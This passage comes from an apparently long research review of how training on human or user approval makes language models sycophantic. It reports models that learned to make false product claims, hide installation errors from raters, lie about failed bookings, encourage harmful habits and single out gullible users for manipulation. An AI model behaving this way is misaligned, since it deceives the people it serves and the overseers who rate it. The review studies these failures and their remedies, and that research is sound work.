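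A separate check supports the simulation to some extent. Thirty people compared two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B every time. With only ten scenarios, the true agreement rate could still be as low as about 70%, and each majority could have been narrow. The simulated customer took the same action as people, such as buying or leaving, 95% of the time.

### Effects outside the shop

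Liang and colleagues then tested the shopping assistants on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the version they used, each question has one true and one false answer, and they counted how often the model gave the true one a higher probability. Compared with the starting model, accuracy fell after training on immediate feedback and rose after training with partial hindsight. This held for both Llama models and for both PPO and DPO.

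The published version of the paper adds HaluEval, a test of hallucination, and TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests. Liang and colleagues report that the harm from immediate feedback persisted on these benchmarks and that hindsight training consistently outperformed the baselines. These results suggest that training changed more than how the models give shopping advice, although choosing between two written answers is an easier test of honesty than advising someone who can't check the facts.

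### Raters who see only part of what happened

The shopper's position is an example of a more general problem. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed RLHF when the policy knows the full situation but the rater sees only part of it. Let s be everything that happened, O(s) the part the rater observes, and G(s) its true value. The rater considers every situation s′ that could lie behind the observation, gives each a probability B, and averages their values:

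G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. If the rater didn't, it learns G_obs instead of G, even with unlimited comparisons from a rater whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. It then trains the policy to make things look good.

Lang and colleagues split the rater's mistake into an overestimation error, E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and an underestimation error, E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Averaged over a policy's behaviour, these satisfy:

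apparent value − true value = E⁺ − E⁻

If neither the truly best policy nor the one that looks best to the rater is best by both standards, the second has higher apparent value and lower true value than the first. The left side must therefore be larger for the second policy, which requires a larger E⁺, a smaller E⁻, or both. This result holds when the same situation always produces the same observation, and it applies to DPO as well as methods with a reward model.

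The paper calls the first failure deceptive inflation. The policy makes the rater overestimate its performance more, and so looks better, whether or not it intends to deceive. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. If the rater doesn't suspect this strongly enough, a failed installation gets a higher reward when the error is hidden than when it is shown.

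The second failure is overjustification, in which the policy makes the rater less likely to underestimate its work but does the task worse. If a successful installation leaves no message, a sceptical rater may assume that the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to print long logs to prove it did the work, even though the rater would rather not read them. A shop assistant could do the same by listing every attribute of every product to a customer who asked about one.

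In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, E⁺ corresponds to the share of answers that people wrongly approved, and E⁻ to the share they wrongly rejected. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, E⁺ rose far more than E⁻ fell, so the gap between approval and correctness grew mostly because of inflation.

Lang and colleagues also tested a learning method that is given a precise description of what the rater sees and believes. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while this method found it in three, one of them by luck. In the fourth, the rater's choices fit more than one set of values, so even a perfect description of the rater's beliefs wasn't enough. Nobody has such a precise description for real tasks.

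### Later feedback or better-informed feedback

A television's resolution is fixed before anyone buys it, so a customer who saw the product table at the end of the conversation could give much the same feedback as one who saw the outcome. Switching from immediate feedback to hindsight changes both the timing and the information, and the information alone might account for the improvement. Another run in which the customer sees the table but not the outcome would separate the two effects.

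Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from Lang and colleagues' because it concerns what people do after the conversation, but the shopping setup fits both descriptions. The raters who judged the advice before the outcome lacked the facts, as did the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment that never saw the story. The shopping setup is more realistic than that experiment in this respect, since real customers often can't check a seller's claims. In cases such as career advice, where the relevant facts don't exist yet, hindsight would give raters information that a fact sheet can't.

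When the outcome has to be simulated, the simulation may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps even when the outcomes come from the assistant's own model of the world, because the reward then no longer depends on what the customer expects. Persuasion raises the reward only if it leads to choices that go well in the simulation, so the assistant is not rewarded for creating false hopes about a choice that fails there.

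Rating advice after a simulated outcome doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a food supplement works, the assistant will earn reward for persuading people to take it. An assistant and a simulator built from the same model are likely to share such errors, much as Liu and colleagues' distilled judges may have shared errors with the gold judge. The shop is an easy case because the outcome follows from fixed product features, so success there is limited evidence that the method works for advice whose results are hard to predict.

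### A closer look at the immediate-feedback assistants

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, examines what the assistants learned from immediate feedback by comparing the models before and after that training. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth. The paper doesn't include an assistant trained with hindsight, so it doesn't directly compare the two kinds of feedback.

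It does show in detail how the false claims changed. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. In these, the assistant's information confirmed that the cheapest product had the requested feature, ruled it out, or left it unspecified. They then recorded how often the assistant claimed that the feature was present:

| Assistant's information | Llama-3-8B, before → after | Llama-2-7B, before → after |
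|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 76.5% → 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 22.3% → 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 18.8% → 70.9% |

Because the three versions were equally common, these figures also indicate how informative a positive claim was to a customer. Before training, Llama-3-8B's product information supported 73% of its positive claims (87.5 out of 87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8). After training, it supported only 39%. For an assistant that always claimed the feature was present, the share would have been 33%.

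The researchers estimated a model's belief by asking it directly whether the product had the feature and reading off the probability of its answer. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between this belief and what the assistant told the customer. It is near 0 when claims follow beliefs, or consistently contradict them, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% interval 0.216 to 0.355), mainly because the claims stopped following the beliefs, so the models had not simply become confused about the products. The researchers acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

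Besides false statements, the paper studies paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. One customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Before training, the assistant correctly recommended one at $302. After training, it promoted one at $268, saying it "may meet your requirement" without mentioning that its filter type was unspecified.

After allowing for other kinds of misleading language, paltering was associated with a drop in customer utility of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after it. These estimates depend on a language model's labels for each kind of language, and human labellers agreed only slightly on paltering (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). The rise in plainly false claims is firmer evidence, because the researchers could check each claim against the product table.

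## User approval as the reward

Liang and colleagues' shoppers rated advice they had asked for and meant to act on. Chatbot companies can collect the same kind of rating from their users for free and train on it. In simulations, models trained this way learned to lie about failed bookings. They also learned to encourage addictions, even when only 2% of users rewarded such answers. Reports on deployed chatbots describe milder effects, such as a more cheerful tone or more flattery, but the companies usually changed other things along with the reward.

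### How users differ from paid annotators

A paid annotator follows written guidelines to compare two answers and has no personal stake in either, whereas a user wants something from the answer and rates it by their own standards. A user who hopes to hear that one more cigarette won't matter may reward an answer that says so. A commentary in Interconnects, an AI newsletter, suggests that sycophancy is likely when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer.

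Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model can also learn more about a user than about an annotator. It usually knows nothing about the annotator who will grade it, so it can exploit only weaknesses common among annotators. A user's messages, and the notes that some chatbots keep between conversations, can reveal what that user will reward.

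Users also rate single answers, whereas annotators usually compare two answers to one prompt. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested whether this difference matters. They randomly kept one answer from each pair in a public set of comparisons and labelled it accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs, so the form of the feedback is probably a minor problem.

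### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and had another language model play the user. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the Llama model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing pairs of answers to compare. They repeated this with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

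| Scenario | User's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, cast doubt on the plan or ignore the error |
| Action advice | Is unsure about a risky step | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | Hints at an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

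In one conversation, a transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection. The trained model replied that one missed dose probably wouldn't make a huge difference.

Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and also in Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It spread between some scenarios. A model trained only on action advice also lied about bookings. Its average rating in the booking scenario was 7.7, compared with 2.9 before training and 8.3 for a model trained on bookings.

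The researchers also had the trained models reason before answering. A few reasoning traces described manipulating the user, but most contained arguments that the harmful answer was good for the user. The behaviour therefore doesn't require an explicit plan to deceive.

### Targeting a small minority

In those runs, every simulated user gave what Williams and colleagues call gameable feedback, meaning that harmful replies could win the user's approval. Having only such users is least realistic for therapy talk, so the researchers added users who rated harmful encouragement poorly. The model also received notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

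Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating everyone else appropriately. For example, the researchers gave it two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife. It helped the independent version look for the causes of his anger, but told the gullible version to shout more often.

The average ratings in therapy talk show why targeting pays:

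| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with 100% gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

Compared with the starting model, the model trained only on gameable users gains 4.31 points from a gameable user and loses 5.37 from anyone else. If p is the probability that a user is gameable, its harmful style pays when:

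4.31p > 5.37(1 − p), or p > 0.55

If 2% of users are gameable, a clue must be about 60 times as common among gameable users as among others to raise the probability that a user is gameable to 55%. A note calling the user gullible easily meets this standard, but an ordinary request for advice doesn't.

The problem would be hard to see in the average rating. In the run with 2% gameable users, those users' ratings rose by 2.2 points, which adds only 0.04 points to the average over all users.

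The model can also learn to target gameable users from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up runs with 50% gameable users, the notes described gameable users as liking red and the rest as liking blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. In another run, both groups sent identical opening messages, so the model had to tell them apart by their next replies. It behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

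### Safety data and vetoes

Williams and colleagues mixed in public data on harmless behaviour, up to 75% of the training examples. This barely reduced the harm in therapy talk, but it improved the model's score on a standard sycophancy test. The test measures how much a user's hint about the answer to a quiz question shifts a model's accuracy. The average shift was 14 points for the starting model, 13 for the model trained with 2% gameable users, and 6 for a therapy-talk model trained with safety data. A developer relying on this test would have seen an improvement in a model that still encouraged harmful habits.

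They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

The vetoes failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, they removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behavior from the remaining borderline ones. If users consistently rate the more indulgent of two acceptable replies higher, training can keep making the policy more indulgent. In action advice and booking, GPT-4o-mini missed many subtle nudges. The booking model stopped lying about success and instead talked users out of booking. It told one person considering a film festival that watching so many subtitles could be tiring.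 GPT-4o-mini was shown the failed booking and instructed that hiding an error was deceptive.

These results depend on how the researchers designed the users. The booking tool always failed, and risky actions in the advice scenario always led to a good experience. The study shows what training can do with gameable feedback, but not how many real users give it. The researchers reply that a small minority of such users would be enough. Their 2% result supports this if the model can recognise those users.

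### Love reactions at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million replies to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three versions used weights of 0.7 for the helpfulness reward and 0.3 for the safety reward, but the weight on predicted love varied.

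| Weight on predicted love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions from real users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The figures for love reactions come from a live experiment with at least a million prompts for each version. About 0.1% of messages receive a love reaction, so a 28% increase means 128 reactions per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%.

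Both versions trained on predicted love became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, especially when the user's message was unclear. People often add a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data.

These goodbyes probably explain little of the gain. If a reply with "bye" still attracts twice the average number of Love reactions, increasing the share of such replies by 2.1 percentage points would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. The cheerful tone is a more likely cause of the rest. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

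Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The difference between scores is more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means the baseline's answer would win about 56% of comparisons with an answer from the version with the highest love weight. This loss is modest, and it doesn't show whether the answers became less accurate. The love reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it offered little protection against answers that were pleasant but wrong.

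### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

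The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that several may have contributed to the sycophancy together. It also reported that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases. Comparing the model before and after the update therefore can't show how much the ratings contributed. A controlled swap would repeat the update with the same data, prompts and memory, but without the new reward.

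OpenAI's decision to launch the update shows a related weakness in using approval to check a model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Tests based on users' approval couldn't reveal a fault that users approved of, particularly when approval was also part of the reward.

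OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and then restored the earlier model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a release, and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is similar to the aim of hindsight ratings. In August, OpenAI reported in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback, but gave no technical details.

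According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored responses to a set of realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward.

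### Political persuasion with real audiences

A reward can also be based on how much an answer changes someone's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measured this with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them.

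The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, a language model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. The selection did not change the language model's weights. Picking the best of n samples produces a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.6 nats for 12 replies, which limited how far each choice could move from the model's usual behaviour.

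In two Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters, selection raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. It increased the smaller model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to 9. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but had no detectable effect on persuasion. Selection raised persuasion less in commercial models, by an average of 0.63 points, perhaps because their draft replies varied less.

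False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. The selected replies contained more claims of fact, and across the study, conversations with more claims were more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become detectably more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards seeing the lost accuracy as a by-product. A grader that rewards persuasion can make a model less accurate without rewarding any particular falsehood.

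They also compared two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The gap is much larger than the effect of selection, but outsiders can't tell which changes in training produced it.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in three stages. They first fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing to write persuasive texts. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, and finally trained it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. They randomly assigned 835 people in the United States to read texts about ten political issues from one of five sources.

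| Source of text | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after adding persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Llama after adding preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on arguments had a clear effect, while the estimated gain from preference training was close to zero. The 95% interval for that gain runs from about −0.05 to +0.06, so preference training could have added as much as three-quarters of what fine-tuning did. It also used pairs drawn from the same arguments as the fine-tuning data, and its learning rate was at least ten times lower. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study or measure the accuracy of the texts.

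Their result doesn't contradict Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that a reward model helped and fine-tuning didn't, because the two studies used different methods. Hackenburg and colleagues measured conversations and used the reward model to choose among newly generated replies at every turn. The other study measured single texts and trained on a fixed set of pairs.

### Which studies hold the prompts fixed

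Hackenburg and colleagues' selection experiment holds the prompts fixed most fully. Random assignment gave both groups the same mix of issues and instructions, and at each turn the reward model chose among replies to the same conversation. Later turns could differ between the groups because people responded to what they had read. The experiment compares selection with no selection, so fully swapping the reward source would require a second reward model, perhaps one that favours accuracy, to choose from the same replies.

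In one run, Williams and colleagues gave gameable and non-gameable simulated users the same opening messages, but the users' later replies and ratings differed. Both kinds of user trained the same model, so the run shows that a model can learn to recognise which kind is grading it, but not what training on either kind alone would produce. In their main experiment, changing the share of gameable users also changed the notes in the prompts.

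Meta's comparison only partly isolates the effect of the reward source. The three versions had the same starting model and training method, but each reward model had its own prompts. Giving more weight to predicted love therefore also gave more influence to prompts from real users. Scoring those prompts with the helpfulness reward model instead would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the prompts.

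Neither the GPT-4o update nor Dalmiere and colleagues' study changed only the grader. OpenAI changed several parts of training at once, and each stage of Dalmiere and colleagues' study continued training the model from the previous stage. None of these studies trains one policy on users' ratings and another on annotators' ratings of answers to the same prompts, so they can't show how much of the harm is specific to user approval and how much would come from any human approval.

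## Questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. A grader with the answer key will reward a reply that corrects them, while a reward model trained on people's preferences may favour one that agrees. With questions like this, researchers can compare different graders on the same prompts, which the studies of user approval do not do. In the main experiment, a reward for correct answers greatly reduced sycophancy, and so did a reward that used no answer key. Models trained with correctness rewards on ordinary problems, where no user suggests an answer, show no such reduction.

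### When a learned reward increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a policy agree more with a false belief. They start from the KL-regularised optimum, which multiplies each answer's starting share by exp(R/β) and rescales. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

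Cov(A, exp(R/β)) / Z = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers, and p is the share of them that agree. The average of exp(R/β) is m₁ among agreeing answers, m₀ among corrections and Z among all answers. Training raises agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) means training changes little if the starting model almost always agrees with the user or almost always corrects the user.

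With a strong KL penalty, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With a weaker penalty, the few highest-scoring answers matter more and can reverse the result. Suppose a starting model agrees 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1. Of the corrections, 90% are curt and get 0, while 10% are unusually well explained and get 3. Corrections then average only 0.3, yet the outcome depends on β:

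| β | m₁ (agreeing) | m₀ (correcting) | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 34% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.91 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 41.2 | 7% |

Best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, depends only on how the rewards rank the answers. In this example, best-of-4 selection would raise agreement to 59%, because four samples include one of the excellent corrections only 25% of the time, and otherwise an agreeing answer usually has the highest reward. Reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 would lower agreement, even with the same reward and the same starting model.

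This may help to explain an early result. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma et al. (2024) found that reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection against the same reward model changed sycophancy in different ways. The paper's appendix describes reinforcement learning against a second reward model, with 52 billion parameters. The policy trained against this model adjusted its feedback and answers more to suit the user, but showed no clear trend in repeating the user's mistakes.

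The choice of reward model can also affect sycophancy. In Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), best-of-N selection with the reward model Starling-RM did not make feedback more sycophantic. Starling-RM was trained only on synthetic preferences, so it may have avoided some human bias, although the language model that generated its training data was itself prone to sycophancy. Another possible reason is that its training data emphasized truthfulness more.

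### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. For a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly, the gap in average reward between the two equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. The average log-odds are about −0.09, because the strong preference for the correction in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preference for agreement in the other nine.

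Raters might favour agreement with the user because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues expect shared misconceptions to matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

For each question with a misleading hint or challenge, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and the rate was similar for all three reward models.

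This measurement predicted how selection would change another model's answers. As N grew, best-of-N selection increased agreement on the questions where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the rest. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

The measured gaps may partly reflect differences in style. The agreeing answers and the corrections came from different instructions, so a reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone could appear to reward agreement. The researchers centred the scores for each question but didn't control for length or tone.

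### A penalty for agreeing

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

In the example with β = 2, the penalty is 2 × log(1.65/1.35) ≈ 0.40, which keeps agreement at its starting level of 30%. With β = 0.5, the penalty is zero because training already reduces agreement. Of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training produces, so it should keep most of what is learned from the reward model. The penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy but does not remove the sycophancy already in the starting model.

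A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of resources and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all of them. They did not train a model with either version. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* tested a related penalty, computed from the reward model's internal activations, and found that it made best-of-N answers less sycophantic.

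The method needs a detector for agreement with the user, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a belief through selective framing. The method also requires someone to know which beliefs are false. For questions with an answer key, rewarding the correct answer is simpler.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) compared a correctness reward with one that needs no answer key. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 true/false questions, each paired with the user's opinion. GRPO sampled 64 responses to each question, and each response gave an answer and estimated what percentage of people would answer "true".

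The reward without an answer key was the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec devised for surveys in 2004. It treats the 64 responses as survey respondents and scores each one in two parts:

information score = log(actual share giving this answer / predicted share giving it)

prediction score = Σ actual share · log(this response's predicted share / actual share)

The predicted share in the first formula is the geometric mean of the group's predictions. The information score is positive if an answer is more common than the group predicted. The sum in the second formula covers both possible answers, and it reaches its maximum of zero when a response predicts the actual shares exactly. The reward is the total of the two scores.

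Suppose the user wrongly insists that a statement is true. In the group, 40% of responses answer "true", but every response predicted 55%:

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (the user's view) | 40% | 55% | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.36 |
| False | 60% | 45% | +0.29 | −0.05 | +0.24 |

Here the correct answer earns a higher reward, even though the grader has no access to it. But if every response had predicted that only 30% would answer "true", agreeing with the user would have earned more. The method therefore depends on accurate predictions. Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise at first, while the predictions were still poor, and it did in four of the five runs that used some version of the score.

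The researchers assume that sampled responses behave like respondents with private opinions and suitably accurate predictions. Under this assumption, they prove that in a very large group, a response that follows the user regardless of its own opinion receives a lower reward on average than one that reports its opinion. The proof concerns expected rewards and does not show that GRPO will reduce sycophancy.

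### Comparison with the answer key

To measure sycophancy, Mytsyk and colleagues asked 100 test questions with and without the user's statement and counted how often the answer changed. They also trained the same model on the same questions with a reward for correctness, and with different weights on the two parts of the truth serum. These results come from a prompt that asked only for an answer, without a prediction:

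| Reward | Answers changed | Accuracy with user's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 80% |
| Truth serum, equal weights | 4% | 93% |
| Correctness | 5% | 97% |
| Prediction score only | 9% | 91% |
| Information score only | 47% | 51% |
| Truth serum, double weight on prediction | 2% | 96% |
| Truth serum, double weight on information | 9% | 92% |

The standard truth serum thus matched the correctness reward, though this comparison is based on only one run of each and 100 questions. With the training prompt, which also asked for a prediction, the final rates were 7% for the truth serum and 2% for correctness.

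Without the prediction score, nothing kept the predictions accurate. The policy collapsed onto a single answer, and its accuracy on the validation questions fell to about 50%. With the training prompt, it changed only about 2% of its answers when the user's statement was added. A policy that always gives the same answer won't change it when the user suggests a wrong one, so a low rate of changed answers is weak evidence of success unless the policy is also accurate.

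The result with the prediction score alone is harder to explain. That score doesn't depend on the response's own answer, yet training with it removed more than half of the sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the training prompt may itself have discouraged agreement with the user, because it told the model that answers more common than expected would be rewarded. Alternatively, responses with the majority answer may also have made better predictions. A run with random rewards on the same prompts would show how much of the improvement came from the scores.

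The researchers also tried other scoring rules that need no answer key. Peer Truth Serum, which gives a larger reward for matching another response when the shared answer is rarer, reduced changed answers by 15 points. Two versions of Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which lacks this bonus for rarity, produced no significant reduction. The bonus may explain the difference, but the rewards from Robust Bayesian Truth Serum are also much noisier.

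The truth serum's effect varied by model. On the same true/false questions, it made little difference to Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, whose rates of changed answers rose by 1 to 3 points. The rate for Phi-3-mini fell by 9 points, but only with a checkpoint that the researchers picked by hand using the correct answers. They trained only SmolLM3-3B with the correctness reward, so the match between the two rewards was shown for only one model.

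When an answer key exists, supervised training may be the better choice. Fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B on the correct answers, with and without the user's opinion in the prompt, reduced changed answers to 1% and used about one-eightieth of the computation. A more elaborate use of correctness rewards did worse. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a tree search to generate reasoning for prompts that contained a user's error or challenge. It rewarded correct final answers and each step that reduced uncertainty about the correct answer, and reported gains in truthfulness of 31.9% to 46.4%. In Mytsyk and colleagues' reconstruction, which differs from the original in several ways, this method reduced changed answers only from 23% to 17%.

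Mytsyk and colleagues warn that the truth serum would preserve a model's false beliefs, because it pushes the model towards the answer that its own knowledge best supports. If the model believes a popular myth and the user correctly disputes it, the truth serum may encourage the model to stand by the myth, while a correctness reward would encourage it to accept the correction.

### Adding a penalty for deference

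A small student project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course tested whether penalising sycophancy adds anything to rewarding correctness. The student trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 science questions with two choices each. In every prompt, the user was "pretty sure" of the wrong choice. One reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The other was the same reward minus a deference penalty. GPT-4.1-mini rated from 0 to 100 how far the response accepted the user's belief, and the penalty was this rating divided by 100.

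| Reward | Change in deference score | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −2.97 | +3.5 points |
| Correctness minus deference, first run | −4.43 | +5.0 points |
| Correctness minus deference, second run | −7.48 | +8.0 points |

The changes are relative to the untrained model on 200 new questions of the same kind. Rewarding correctness alone reduced deference a little, and the penalty seems to have reduced it further. But the two runs with the penalty differed by about 3 points, more than the gap between the first of them and the single run with the correctness reward. The same judge supplied the penalty and measured the result, so the policy may have learned to avoid phrases that this judge counts as deferential. A measure of sycophancy based on the model's activations rose slightly in both runs with the penalty.

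The design also allows a shortcut. Because the user was always wrong and there were only two choices, a policy could get the maximum score for correctness by contradicting the user every time, without knowing any science. The test questions had the same pattern, so the results would not reveal whether a policy had learned this shortcut. Adding prompts in which the user is right would remove it.

### Correctness rewards without false hints

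Answer checkers usually score plain mathematics or coding problems in which no user states a belief. The sampled answers therefore can't agree or disagree with a user, and the reward has no direct effect on sycophancy. Any change in sycophancy has to generalize from what the policy learns about solving problems.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, offer some evidence on this. They tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, two open models whose final training stage used verifiable rewards. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after that stage:

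| Test | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 63.8 → 67.9 | 45.1 → 45.7 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 81.8 → 93.5 | 92.0 → 93.5 |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 87.9 → 86.8 | 73.7 → 74.0 |

Only one of the six rates fell, by about a point. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions changed the most, rising 11.7 points. Without a second grader on the same prompts, we can't tell whether the correctness reward caused the rise, but these results make it unlikely that this kind of training reliably removes sycophancy as a side effect.

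Yang and colleagues also found that most of the sycophancy was present before any grader was involved. On all three tests and in all three model families, sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of what it was after preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

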